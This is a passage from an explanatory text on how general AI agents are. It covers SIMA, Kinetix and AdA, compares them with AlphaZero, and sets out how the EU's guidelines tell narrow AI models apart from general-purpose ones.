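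Later projects applied the same idea in other environments. DeepMind's SIMA, from 2024, follows written instructions in ordinary language, such as "chop down a tree", in commercial video games. An agent trained on all the games except one did nearly as well on the missing game, on average, as an agent trained only on that game. The same year, a group at Oxford University released Kinetix, which generates millions of small two-dimensional physics tasks. Agents trained on these could solve some hand-designed tasks they hadn't seen. For SIMA 2, in 2025, DeepMind put a Gemini model at the centre of the agent, so its success in new games doesn't show what game training alone can do.

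All these agents are also limited to the world they trained in. AdA has the same body and the same kinds of object in every task, and it can't play chess unless someone builds the game in XLand and trains it there. It is general across billions of tasks, but they all belong to one family. That is still a large step beyond AlphaZero, and it came from changing what the agent trained on. Spending the same extra computation on AlphaZero's chess training would only have made it better at chess.

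### A legal test of generality

European regulators had to decide where the boundary between narrow and general systems lies, because the EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies that offer general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, use two signs of generality as a starting point: more than $10^{23}$ operations of training computation, and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. A model that meets both is still exempt if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a smaller model can count as general if it competently does many different ones. For example, a model trained to play chess or video games with $10^{24}$ operations, ten times the threshold, falls outside the definition because it generates neither language nor images and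 can only play its games. A speech-to-text model trained with the same amount of computation does generate language, but it is also outside the definition because its task is narrow.
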